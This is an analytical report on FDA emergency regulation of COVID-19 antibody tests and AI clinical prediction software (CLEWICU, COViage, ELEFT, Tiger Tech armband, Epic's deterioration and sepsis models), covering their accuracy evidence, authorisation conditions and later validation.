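| Positive | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Negative | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

If 500 of 10,000 people tested have antibodies, a test that detects 90% of them gives 450 true positives. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 people without antibodies, it gives 475 false positives. The positive predictive value is 450 out of 925, or about 49%. More than half of the people who tested positive would be wrong to think they had had the virus, and some of them would have stopped being careful because of the result.

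FDA's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance* lists a similar real test, from the company ADVAITE, with a sensitivity of 90.0%, a specificity of 95.2%, and a positive predictive value of 49.6% at 5% prevalence. If 20% of the population had antibodies, the positive predictive value of the test that just meets the thresholds would rise to about 82%.

For places with few infections, the FDA suggested a second test, preferably one that detects antibodies to a different part of the virus. If the two tests are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the second would confirm 405 of the 450 true positives and only about 24 of the 475 false ones. This raises the positive predictive value to about 94%. However, requiring two positive results misses 95 of the 500 people with antibodies, compared with 50 for one test.

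Unvalidated tests were a weak basis even for population surveys, a more modest use that was one of the FDA's reasons for allowing early sales. In the example, 9.25% of people test positive although only 5% have antibodies. Statisticians can correct for this, but they need to know the test's specificity. If they assume it is 95% when it is really 92%, they will estimate that about 8.4% of people have antibodies.

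### How little 75 samples can show

The calculation above takes a specificity of 95% as known, but a manufacturer only had to estimate it from 75 negative samples. A test could give at most three false positives on those samples and still meet the threshold, since 72 correct out of 75 is 96% and 71 is just under 95%.

By the statistical method that openFDA uses, a specificity of 72 out of 75 runs has a 95% confidence interval of 88.9% to 98.6%. At 5% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, only 30% of positive results would be correct at the low end of that range, compared with 78% at the high end. A regulator could not tell from that result whether the test was fairly good or very poor.

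Many borderline tests therefore passed or failed by chance. A test with a true specificity of 93%, which should fail, would have about a 22% chance of passing on 75 samples. One with a true specificity of 96%, which should pass, would have about a 35% chance of failing. Errors in sensitivity matter less for the positive predictive value. If a test got 27 out of 30 right by luck and its true sensitivity was only 74%, its positive predictive value would be 44% rather than 49%.

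West and colleagues recommended at least 100 samples of each kind, and ideally several hundred. Using 100 samples would have made little difference, because the confidence interval for 95 correct out of 100 still runs from 88.8% to 97.8%. For 950 correct out of 1,000, it runs from 93.5% to 96.2%.

Positive samples were scarce early in the epidemic, but blood banks held negative ones from before 2020, so it is harder to see why the FDA asked for so few of those. Abbott tested one of its products on 2,008 negative samples and got 2,000 right, which puts its specificity between 99.2% and 99.8%. In March 2021 the FDA began accepting slightly lower results, such as a combined sensitivity of 87% instead of 90%, from manufacturers that had tested enough samples.

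### Removing the tests

The NCI laboratory tested Chembio's product on 21 April 2020. At 5% prevalence, fewer than one in five of its positive results would have been correct. The FDA revoked the product's emergency use authorization on 16 June, eight weeks after the test, and later revoked Autobio's.

Most of the other tests the agency acted against had no EUA to revoke. By 1 February 2021 it had removed 225 listings from its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on import alert. The 225 tests had been on sale under the notification policy, although Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests* described their removal as withdrawn authorisations. By May 2021, when West and colleagues published their study, 240 tests had been barred from distribution and 75 tests of antibodies and other immune responses had received an EUA. An EUA is temporary, so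 passing the review did not guarantee that a test could stay on sale in the long term.

There were no recalls. The FDA advised health care providers to stop using the barred tests but did not require it. Clinics could keep using the kits they already had, and West and colleagues feared that third parties might resell leftover kits. Buyers bore some of the cost, and Virginia Tech, a university, sued for reimbursement. A ban on future sales also could not help people who had already acted on a false result.

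Javitt and colleagues say the FDA quietly gave antibody tests a lower priority for review because companies could sell them in the meantime. Some applications waited for months. Hospital systems and state governments often preferred authorised tests, so the delay put good tests at a disadvantage. It also let bad tests stay on sale until the FDA reviewed them.

On 28 April the FDA had also created a faster route, an "umbrella" EUA that would cover any test that met its standards on the NCI's panel. Manufacturers overwhelmed the NCI with requests, and the FDA closed the scheme on 21 July without authorising any tests under it.

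### Should the FDA have let the tests be sold at all?

Shuren and Stenzel concluded that their March policy "was flawed" and that they should have required authorisation before any sale. MedTech Dive reports that they partly blamed the flood of tests on officials who promoted them and insurers who covered unsupported uses. But they accepted that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen." West and colleagues reached a similar view and wanted the FDA to abolish the notification route and to have accuracy thresholds and independent testing in place from the start of the next emergency.

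Javitt and colleagues made the opposing case in August 2020, six months before Shuren and Stenzel's article. They drew on the weeks before the March policy, when the FDA had been strict. American laboratories often develop diagnostic tests for their own use, and the FDA usually lets them do so without review, but for COVID-19 it required an EUA. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a test with an EUA, but it did not work properly, and other laboratories could not legally use their own tests. Javitt and colleagues say this left the country without an alternative for several crucial weeks while the virus was spreading.

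The legal scholars Barbara Evans and Ellen Wright Clayton have argued that the emergency statute covers medical "products" and gives the FDA no new power over laboratory services. In August 2020 the health department sided with the laboratories on different grounds, ruling that the FDA could not require advance review of their tests without first making a formal regulation. Kalah Auchincloss, a former FDA deputy chief of staff, warned that the decision could flood the market with faulty tests again.

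Both accounts seem right about the episode they describe. In February the developers were laboratories that would run the tests themselves, and the alternative to their tests was a faulty test or none. In March and April many of the sellers were marketing other companies' products, often from abroad, and most people lost little by going without an antibody test. The February shortage also made the later problem worse. According to West and colleagues, people wanted antibody tests partly because they had been unable to get a diagnostic test when they were ill.

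Shuren and Stenzel's rule against any unreviewed test goes further than their evidence supports. They observed that few companies had used a similar notification route for diagnostic tests, and that false claims and falsified data were much less common with those tests. The harm from skipping review depended on who sold the test and what buyers thought a result meant. There is now much the same dispute over rules that allow AI systems to be used before anyone has assessed them.

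Shuren and Stenzel's more practical proposal was to have a government testing laboratory ready before the next outbreak. Javitt and colleagues complained about the NCI's delays, but they also saw merit in a central laboratory that tested products at no charge. The laboratory work itself does not seem to have caused the delays, since openFDA gives a single date for most of the evaluations. The laboratory had to be set up during the crisis, and it needed blood from people who had recovered, which cannot be collected before a new disease appears. According to CLP Magazine's *Covid-19 molecular diagnostic testing*, Shuren and Stenzel had earlier urged the government to agree with other countries on sharing patient samples as soon as a threat emerges. The FDA has since finalised guidance on how manufacturers should validate tests for new pathogens in an emergency. According to RAPS's *FDA slashes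 number of analytical tests for IVDs*, the guidance calls for fewer laboratory studies than before.

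## AI software authorised for COVID-19 patients, 2020 to 2026

Antibody tests went on sale before the FDA had seen any data on them. For AI software the agency kept to its usual emergency procedure, in which a company applied, FDA staff looked at its evidence, and the company could sell the product only once it had EUA. FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs*, a list of authorisations that fit under no other heading, includes four products that use machine learning:

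- CLEWICU, from the Israeli company CLEW Medical, which predicts deterioration in intensive care (26 May 2020);
- COViage, from the Californian company Dascena, which does a similar job for hospital patients with COVID-19 (24 September 2020);
- ELEFT, which looks for a weak heart in an electrocardiogram (first authorised on 11 May 2020 and reissued to another company, Anumana, on 15 March 2023);
- the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, an armband that screens people at the door for signs of infection (19 March 2021).

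CLEWICU has left the fullest set of documents, including a correction made within days of its authorisation and two later clearances.

### The evidence for CLEWICU in May 2020

CLEWICU uses vital signs, laboratory results, medications and nursing assessments from a hospital's records to warn staff about patients likely to deteriorate within eight hours. In 2020 it had two models. The respiratory model predicted which patients would need a breathing tube, and the blood-pressure model predicted which would need drugs to support their circulation (haemodynamic instability).

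In its authorisation letter, the FDA (2020) relied on a retrospective study, in which CLEW ran the models on stored patient records, and on a test of whether staff could use the software correctly. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020), CLEW built the models on records from 2006 to 2017 from seven intensive care units at two University of Massachusetts hospitals. It tested them on records from December 2019 to March 2020 from seven units at two hospitals of WakeMed, a North Carolina health system.

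This was external validation, which many models never undergo. But neither dataset included any COVID-19 patients. Nobody had tested the software on the disease, so the FDA had to assume that these patients would show similar warning signs to others in intensive care. The letter also cited no measured benefit. The FDA reasoned that early warnings would help staff prioritise the sickest patients, and that monitoring patients from another room would reduce staff contact with those who were infected.

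### The tables before and after the correction

On 2 June, a week after the authorisation, CLEW emailed the FDA to say that the performance tables in its fact sheet and instructions needed correcting. The FDA (2020) agreed to the changes in a letter of 30 June. MedTech Dive had reported some of the original figures in May, and the corrected ones appear in CLEW Medical's *CLEWICU* (2020), the revised instructions for use:

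| | Original, May 2020 | Corrected, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory model: positive predictive value | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Respiratory model: median warning | 3.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Blood-pressure model: positive predictive value | 19% | 18.5% |
| Blood-pressure model: median warning | 3.5 hours | 3.7 hours |

MedTech Dive did not report the original sensitivities. The corrected ones were 53.7% for the respiratory model and 56.9% for the blood-pressure model.

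The correction was small, and the FDA would probably have made the same decision with the right figures. The respiratory model looks weak in either version. If only 4.7% of its alerts were correct, staff would get about 20 false alarms for every correct one. CLEW's percentages and confidence limits also fit a test set with only 54 intubations, of which the model predicted 29. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could have been as low as 40%.

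The FDA's June letter identifies the tables that changed but refers to CLEW's email for a description of the mistake. A later reviewer would want to read that email, because a copying error matters much less than an error in deciding which alerts counted as correct.

The revised instructions contain another set of results that matters more for anyone judging the software in use. CLEWICU could draw on 80 kinds of data, but few hospitals would supply all of them all the time. CLEW therefore reran the test with fewer:

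| Kinds of data available | Respiratory: sensitivity | Respiratory: positive predictive value | Blood pressure: sensitivity | Blood pressure: positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 53.7% | 4.7% | 56.9% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 53.7% | 5.3% | 57.4% | 18.8% |
| 40 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 49.7% | 19.2% |
| 26 | 25.9% | 8.2% | 27.4% | 35.8% |

With 26 kinds of data, both models missed almost three-quarters of the patients they were supposed to find. The share of correct alerts went up only because the software gave far fewer alerts. Two hospitals could therefore run the same version of CLEWICU, with the same settings, and get very different results because one had connected more of its records. To judge how well the system was likely to work, a reviewer needs to know which data were connected as well as the version number.

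### What the FDA kept and what it waived

The conditions in CLEW's authorisation letter determine much of what a reviewer could recover years later, because some of them preserve evidence and some of the waivers remove a duty to create it.

| The FDA's choice | Effect on a later review |
|---|---|
| Kept: CLEW needs the FDA's agreement to change the software, its labelling or its authorised use | The agency has a dated trail of changes, including the June correction |
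| Kept: CLEW records which hospitals receive the software, through its licences | A reviewer can find every site |
| Kept: hospitals maintain "records of device usage" | A reviewer can learn that the system ran, but each hospital decides what to write down |
| Kept: CLEW and hospitals report adverse events | Obvious harms may come to light, but missed predictions probably will not |
| Kept: CLEW holds all records connected with the EUA until the FDA says otherwise, and shows them on request | Old evidence should survive |
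| Waived: quality-system rules | CLEW has no duty under those rules to document how it designed, tested and changed the software |
| Waived: reports of corrections and removals | CLEW can repair or pull the software without filing the usual report |
| Waived: unique device identifiers, registration and listing | Linking a patient's record to a particular product and version is harder |

Adverse event reports are better suited to devices that break than to prediction models, whose errors look like ordinary illness. If CLEWICU gave no warning before a patient needed a breathing tube, staff would see a very sick patient getting worse and have little reason to suspect the software. A miss was not a malfunction either, because according to CLEW's own instructions, users should expect the model to miss nearly half of such patients. A busy nurse would also be unlikely to report one false alarm among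 20.

The quality-system waiver probably caused the most difficulty for later reviewers. The waived rules require a manufacturer to review and approve every design change and document it in the device's master record, even if the change is too minor to need the FDA's permission. Without that record, it is hard to reconstruct how a model got from its first version to its current one. The requirement to get the FDA's agreement to changes partly compensates for this, but it does not cover development work done before the EUA.

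A reasonable argument for the waiver is that a small company with a useful product might need months to set up a full quality system, and the emergency could be over by then. The argument is weaker for CLEW, which had already applied for ordinary clearance and would have to meet the quality-system rules to sell the product under that clearance.

In the letter, the FDA also did not ask CLEW to measure how well the models predicted deterioration in COVID-19 patients once hospitals were using them. It had the power to ask, and less than a year later it used that power for the Tiger Tech armband.

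### Ordinary clearance for one of the two models

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k) application, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA cleared CLEWICU this way on 9 January 2021. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA clearance documents, lists a review time of 297 days, so CLEW must have applied in mid-March 2020, about ten weeks before it got the EUA. The EUA allowed hospitals to use CLEWICU while the 510(k) review continued.

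For the clearance, CLEW extended the WakeMed data to cover 5 November 2019 to 30 June 2020, still from seven units in two hospitals. The blood-pressure model now had a sensitivity of 60.6% and a positive predictive value of 22.3%, and gave a median warning of 3.0 hours. The confidence interval for sensitivity, 56.9% to 63.9%, was much narrower than in the earlier test, which implies several times as many cases.

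This was better evidence of the same kind. The study was again retrospective, used the same hospitals, and overlapped with the earlier one in time. The extra months covered the start of the pandemic, so the data may well have included patients with COVID-19, but the public summary gives no separate result for them. According to MedTech Dive, WakeMed was also testing the system at the time of the EUA. If staff there acted on its alerts, some correct predictions would have looked like false alarms, a problem the summary does not address.

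The FDA accepted the figures because the software only displays a warning, hours ahead, about patients whom staff are already watching closely. That is a fair reason to tolerate many false alarms, but it doesn't show that patients do better with the software, which CLEW's study was not designed to measure.

The clearance left out the respiratory model and instead included a new model that identified patients at low risk of deterioration. The new model found only about a fifth of these patients but rarely labelled others as low-risk. The FDA's documents do not explain the change, but two reasons seem plausible. CLEW compared its product with Edwards Lifesciences' Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index, which predicts low blood pressure and belongs to a regulatory category for software that predicts cardiovascular events. Respiratory failure does not fit that category. The evidence for the respiratory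 model was also thin, with 54 intubations and a positive predictive value below 5%.

The choice of comparison is a little awkward for the FDA. In its May letter, the agency said that no cleared device offered this kind of predictive screening and that CLEWICU had no adequate, approved and available alternative. Yet Edwards's product was on the market by then, and in clearing CLEWICU the FDA treated the two as having the same intended use. The agency could reply that Edwards's product did not predict respiratory failure, but it did not clear that half of CLEWICU in 2021.

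The FDA cleared a revised version of CLEWICU in January 2024, but again did not clear the respiratory model. A trade report published four months later still described CLEW's models as predicting respiratory failure (Barbella, 2024). As far as these sources show, the EUA is the only permission the respiratory model has had in the United States.

### The 2024 version and its plan for future changes

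By 2024 CLEW had retrained its models to use 50 kinds of data instead of 80. The 2020 results had suggested that this would not make them perform worse. CLEW tested the new version on two sets of stored records. According to the FDA summary on Innolitics, the researchers fed each patient's data to the models in the order it had arrived, from admission to discharge, and recorded the time of every alert. The models could use only what staff would have known at each moment. A reviewer could use the same method to replay an older version.

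| Blood-pressure model | Test data | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUA, as corrected | WakeMed, December 2019 to March 2020 | 56.9% | 18.5% |
| 2021 clearance | WakeMed, November 2019 to June 2020 | 60.6% | 22.3% |
| 2024 clearance | University of Massachusetts, 6,534 patient stays | 63% | 12% |
| 2024 clearance | MIMIC-III research database, 5,069 patient stays | 69% | 10% |

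The positive predictive value in 2024 was about half what it had been in 2021, with seven to nine false alarms for each correct one, up from three or four. The value also falls when fewer patients need the treatment, so the drop does not prove that the model had got worse. The new version still passed because the target was only 10%. CLEW said the same criteria had applied to the first clearance, so the 2021 version had exceeded the target by a wide margin.

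The 2024 clearance also let hospitals use the software outside intensive care, for example in step-down units, recovery rooms and the critical care areas of emergency departments. Hospitals had asked for this, and CLEW argued that the software already ran on a network, that staff in those areas had similar training, and that installation would be the same. These arguments concern whether staff can use CLEWICU in a recovery room, not how often its alerts would be correct there. Accuracy could differ because fewer patients may need drugs to support their circulation.

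The FDA approved a "predetermined change control plan" at the same time. The plan lets CLEW make specified changes to the system's input data without a new application (Brusco, 2024). A retrained blood-pressure model must reach a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 10%, and a retrained low-risk model must reach a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 25%. CLEW must test each retrained version on data completely separate from the training data. The company has to apply again if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

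Such a plan suits software that needs regular updating, and it gives a reviewer a minimum standard set in advance, which most of the 2020 documents lack. But because that minimum is fixed, an update could be clearly worse than the version it replaces and still be allowed, provided it stays above 60% and 10%. Anyone reviewing CLEWICU in a few years will also depend on CLEW's own records to learn which version a hospital was running on a given day, though the quality-system rules now require the company to keep those records.

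*Application of machine learning models to biomedical and information system signals*, published in the medical journal *Chest* in 2024, tested whether CLEWICU's machine-learning alerts predicted intubation and the use of circulation-supporting drugs better than bedside monitors or a telemedicine system's alerts. According to Brusco, CLEW said the study showed its predictions to be at least five times more accurate than the telemedicine alerts, with 50 times fewer alarms than other monitoring systems. If that holds up, nine false alarms per correct one may still be an improvement on a normal ward. The study compared predictions, so it does not show whether using CLEWICU reduced deaths.

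### COViage: tested on 25 patients who needed ventilators

Dascena's COViage used seven inputs: age, sex, heart rate, temperature, breathing rate and two blood-pressure readings. It calculated a patient's risk only once, as soon as the hospital's records contained all seven. In its authorisation letter, the FDA (2020) warned that the result might become less relevant as the patient's condition changed.

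Unlike CLEW, Dascena had tested its product on people with the disease. The test covered adults with COVID-19 admitted to three hospitals between 1 March and 3 June 2020, and none of these hospitals had supplied the training data. FDA's *COViage Instructions for Use* gives the results as percentages with confidence intervals. For respiratory failure, they match these numbers of patients:

| | Needed a ventilator | Did not | Total |
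|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 18 | 79 | 97 |
| Not high risk | 7 | 82 | 89 |
| Total | 25 | 161 | 186 |

COViage labelled as high risk 18 of the 25 patients who went on to need a ventilator, a sensitivity of 72%. With so few ventilated patients, the confidence interval ran from 54% to 90%. The specificity was 51%. COViage labelled 97 patients high risk, more than half of the total, so the label did little to help a crowded hospital decide whom to watch. A random selection of 97 patients would be expected to include 13 of the 25. The results for blood pressure were similar, with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 53%, and are consistent with a test that included 24 patients who needed treatment.

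These figures seem to show little benefit, even against a legal standard of only "may be effective". The agency could argue that the harm was also limited, since doctors were instructed not to rely on the result alone. The greater risk was probably false reassurance, because 7 of the 89 patients whom COViage did not label high risk ended up on a ventilator.

The FDA attached much the same conditions to COViage as to CLEWICU, granted the same waivers and did not require a follow-up study. This was a missed opportunity, because COViage would have been unusually easy to check, as it needed only seven routine measurements and doctors could not change its thresholds. By the end of 2020, American hospitals had treated very large numbers of COVID-19 patients, and Dascena could have run the algorithm on a few thousand of their stored records.

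### ELEFT: two companies and one name

ELEFT, the "ECG Low Ejection Fraction Tool", analyses a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram for signs of an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, according to Anumana's *Instructions for Use ECG Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT)* (2023). The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Under the EUA, doctors could use the software on adults who had or might have COVID-19, to look for heart problems that could affect their treatment. They were still supposed to order an echocardiogram where a patient needed one, because this ultrasound scan of the heart measures the ejection fraction more directly.

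In May 2020 the FDA issued Eko Devices an emergency use authorisation (EUA) for software that uses ECGs to detect low ejection fraction in COVID-19 patients. It reissued the EUA to Anumana almost three years later (FDA, 2023). On 28 September 2023 it gave ordinary clearance to Anumana's "Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm", which has the same purpose but is not limited to COVID-19 patients (FDA, 2023).

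That product had far more data behind it than the other three did at authorisation. The summary on Innolitics describes a database of 93,722 Mayo Clinic patients who had an electrocardiogram and an echocardiogram within two weeks of each other. The company developed the algorithm on this database and then tested it in a separate clinical study. Hospitals were doing both tests on the same patients long before the pandemic, so this kind of evidence is available at any time. The echocardiogram result also does not depend on what the software predicted, so it provides an independent check that is missing for models that forecast deterioration.

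A later reviewer who searched for the 2020 product by its name and first maker would find a clearance for a different device. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that on 28 March 2024 the agency cleared another product called ELEFT, the Eko Low Ejection Fraction Tool, made by the company that had held the original EUA. Hagen reports in *Eko Health's AI-enabled cardiac tool receives FDA clearance* that the new tool works through an Eko stethoscope and takes 15 seconds. The clearance for analysing electrocardiograms of the original kind belongs to a different company, Anumana, and is under a different product name.

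### Tiger Tech: an authorisation with a study attached

The Tiger Tech monitor is an armband with optical sensors that measure the pulse in the upper arm for three to five minutes. A machine-learning model checks the readings for patterns associated with conditions such as abnormal blood clotting, which COVID-19 can cause. The monitor shows a red light if the model finds these patterns, green if it does not, and blue if the result is inconclusive. Schools and workplaces could use it on people who had already passed a temperature check, and turn away those who got a red light.

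The FDA had two studies that compared the armband with laboratory (PCR) tests in people without symptoms (FDA, *Fact Sheet for Users*, 2021). In the hospital study, the armband flagged 68 of 69 infected people and wrongly flagged 22 of 398 others. In the school study, it flagged all 7 infected people and none of the other 412.

Chance cannot explain the difference in false alarms, which mattered for the armband's intended use. If a workplace screened 10,000 people, of whom 100 were infected, an armband with the hospital's error rates would correctly flag about 99 people and wrongly flag about 547, so only 15% of those flagged would be infected. With the school's error rates, there would be no false alarms. One possible reason for the gap is that sepsis, cancer and severe allergic reactions can produce similar signals, and people in hospitals are more likely to have these conditions. Nobody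 could tell from the two studies which error rates to expect in a factory or an airport.

The FDA dealt with this by requiring more evidence as a condition of the EUA. Tiger Tech had to obtain same-day PCR results for 100 consecutive people with a red light and 1,000 with a green light. At least 30 red and 100 green cases were due six months after the first sales, another 35 red and 450 green at nine months, and the rest at twelve. The company also had to collect information on the device's performance at sites outside the study.

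The agency was also more exact about the armband's records than about CLEW's. CLEW's hospitals had to keep "records of device usage", a term the agency did not define, while users of the armband had to record the place, the user's name, the number of people screened, the number of red lights and any same-day PCR results for employees or students. The totals would help a reviewer work out the armband's sensitivity and specificity. That calculation requires the number of people who got each result, as well as the follow-up study's findings on what share of red lights were right and what share of green lights were wrong.

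As written, this is the best-designed condition in any of the four authorisations. Tiger Tech does not appear to have published any results. The letter required the company to send them to the FDA but not to make them public, so the agency may have results that buyers of the armband never saw. Sales may also have been too low for the company to finish the study, or even to begin it.

### The end of the device authorisations

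The EUAs rest on declarations under section 564 that are separate from the COVID-19 public health emergency. The emergency expired on 11 May 2023, but the declarations continued for another three years. All four AI products were still on the FDA's list in November 2023.

On 29 June 2026 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, determined that circumstances no longer justified emergency use. Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026) summarises the official notice, which ends three declarations on diagnostic tests, protective masks and respirators, and other medical devices. The termination takes effect on 26 December 2026, after 180 days. Respiratory Therapy reports that drugs and biological products get 12 months and that the department cited declining reliance on emergency products.

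Companies have had longer to prepare than those 180 days suggest. The FDA published its guidance on the change, FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices Issued Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs)* (2023), in March 2023. Its central policy, as set out in FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*, is that the agency "does not intend to object" if a company keeps distributing its device after the declaration ends, on three conditions:

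- the company has submitted an application for ordinary marketing permission;
- the FDA has accepted the application before the declaration ends;
- the FDA has not yet made a final decision on it.

The FDA accepts an application if it is complete, before judging whether the product works. A company whose application is accepted on 23 December can therefore keep selling the product throughout the review, on the evidence it had in 2020. CLEW's first review took 297 days. This arrangement prevents a slow review from cutting hospitals off from a good product, and it gives companies a strong reason to apply. But the product has no authorisation during the review, and the company relies on the FDA's stated intention not to act.

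CLEW's blood-pressure model and Anumana's algorithm have ordinary clearance, so they do not need the emergency declaration. CLEW's respiratory model was in neither the 2021 nor the 2024 clearance, so it loses its legal basis on 26 December unless the company has obtained or applied for permission separately. COViage and the Tiger Tech armband also need ordinary permission, or an accepted application, to stay on sale.

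Software already installed in hospitals is a harder problem than future sales. Under the 2020 fact sheet for CLEWICU, hospitals could no longer use it once the EUA ended. The exception that let patients finish a course of hydroxychloroquine might cover someone under monitoring on 26 December, but presumably not patients admitted later. An installed program will keep producing scores until somebody switches it off. The licence records that the FDA required of CLEW and Dascena would let the agency find the hospitals concerned.

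The FDA can let these authorisations expire without deciding whether any of the products worked. When it revoked the EUAs for hydroxychloroquine and some antibody tests, it did so after reviewing new evidence, and it published its reasons. If COViage's authorisation lapses because the emergency is over, a hospital that used it on several thousand patients will not learn from the lapse whether it worked.

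## Hospital risk scores used on COVID-19 patients before they were validated

CLEW and Dascena needed the FDA's permission before hospitals could use their software on COVID-19 patients. More than 100 hospitals used Epic's Deterioration Index for much the same purpose, but Epic needed no permission. A later reviewer therefore has no authorisation letter or fact sheet to start from and must rely on the hospitals' patient records, which sometimes include every score the index produced. Researchers have used such records to test the index and a related product, Epic's sepsis model, and have found several ways such tests can mislead.

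### Adoption in spring 2020

Epic developed its Deterioration Index on data from three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016 (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*). Every 15 minutes, the index uses a patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a greater risk that within 12 to 38 hours the patient will die or need a rapid-response team, resuscitation or intensive care.

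The index uses data already in Epic's record system, so hospitals could adopt it quickly. By 24 April 2020 dozens were using it on COVID-19 patients, although KFF Health News noted that a hospital would normally test such a tool on hundreds of patients first. On 18 May Epic (2020) announced that 21 organisations were using the index for COVID-19 and that it had released an update to help them measure how well the index worked on those patients. Hospitals set very different thresholds and used the scores in conflicting ways.

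Reuter found that three large health systems, Duke Health, UC San Francisco Health and Dignity Health, used no machine learning in their pandemic response. Duke's chief officer for data quality doubted that a model suited to conditions one month would still suit them the next.

No regulator had to authorise the index because the FDA did not treat most software that gives clinicians recommendations as a medical device. That left Epic and the hospitals to vet it. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and applies only if clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, which is doubtful here. According to a commentary from Brown University (2021), physicians received a list of the variables and a rough estimate of each one's influence, but could not examine the underlying data or calculations. Epic's sepsis model also reached hundreds of hospitals without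 FDA authorisation. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes the first AI software for sepsis that the agency authorised, a different product called the Sepsis ImmunoScore.

### The Michigan test of the index

Michigan Medicine could test the index unusually well because it had been calculating scores for all its hospital patients since late 2018 without using them in any clinical protocol. Singh and colleagues studied 392 COVID-19 admissions between 9 March and 20 May 2020, leaving out patients who went straight to intensive care. They checked whether high scores came before intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death.

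They say clinicians were blinded to the scores. Reuter reports that Michigan's rapid-response teams used the scores as a support tool but does not say when. If the teams began doing so before 20 May, the blinding was incomplete.

The index had an AUC of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.84. With intensive care doctors on the team, the researchers chose 68.8 as the threshold for high risk. Their percentages match these numbers of patients:

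| | Deteriorated | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 68.8 | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| Never reached 68.8 | 63 | 275 | 338 |
| Total | 103 | 289 | 392 |

Seventy-four percent of patients with a high score deteriorated, but the index missed 63 of the 103 patients who deteriorated. The median correct warning came 24 hours before the patient deteriorated, but a quarter came no more than 1.4 hours before.

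The 90% threshold that Michigan Medicine considered too weak for field-hospital decisions was a score of 37.9. It came from the 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated. The percentages imply that about 50 of them had stayed below it, five of whom later got worse. (The paper gives the group's size as 14, which does not fit its other figures.)

These results supported using the index to pick out a small group for extra attention, but not relying on it as an early warning system or moving patients to lower-level care on the score alone. Singh and colleagues found no sign of bias against Black patients, who made up 43% of the patients studied, but the sample was too small to rule it out. They chose the thresholds using the same patients they tested them on, which tends to overstate a model's performance, and they recommended testing the thresholds elsewhere.

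Other studies mostly found a similar AUC. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies, including the one by Singh and colleagues, and got 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Hospitals that had adopted the index before independent validation therefore had a score about as good as Epic claimed. But results varied between studies, from 0.63 in a study of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85. The positive predictive value was also lower among ordinary patients. In a study of seven Yale New Haven hospitals, where deterioration was much rarer, only 14% of patients who reached a score of 54 deteriorated.

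### The sepsis model and its replacement

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and others published an external validation in 2021, based on nearly 40,000 Michigan hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the two sides had measured different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher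 alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. The model was already missing two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more.

In 2022 Epic brought out a second version, which uses a different type of model and which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

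| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Still, at least 74% of the patients the new version flagged did not develop sepsis. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded from these figures patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

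Nobody withdrew the first version. It had no authorisation for a regulator to revoke, so each hospital decided for itself whether to stop using it. In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 organisations were still using it, while 95 had moved to the second version. Michigan Medicine, whose researchers had exposed the weakness, sent staff alerts from the first version until it switched in late 2024. Wong and colleagues say that the four health systems could not turn off the alerts, even to run a cleaner test, because they depended on them for clinical care. A poor model can stay in use for years if removing it is acceptable only when there is a replacement.

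### Rebuilding performance from hospital records

If a hospital never evaluated its model, a reviewer can still evaluate it by running it on stored inputs. This takes five steps, and a choice made at any of them can change the result.

1. Fix the version. Because hospitals can retrain the second sepsis model, a version number is not enough. The reviewer needs the trained model itself, its dates of use, the alert threshold and any rule for muting repeat alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

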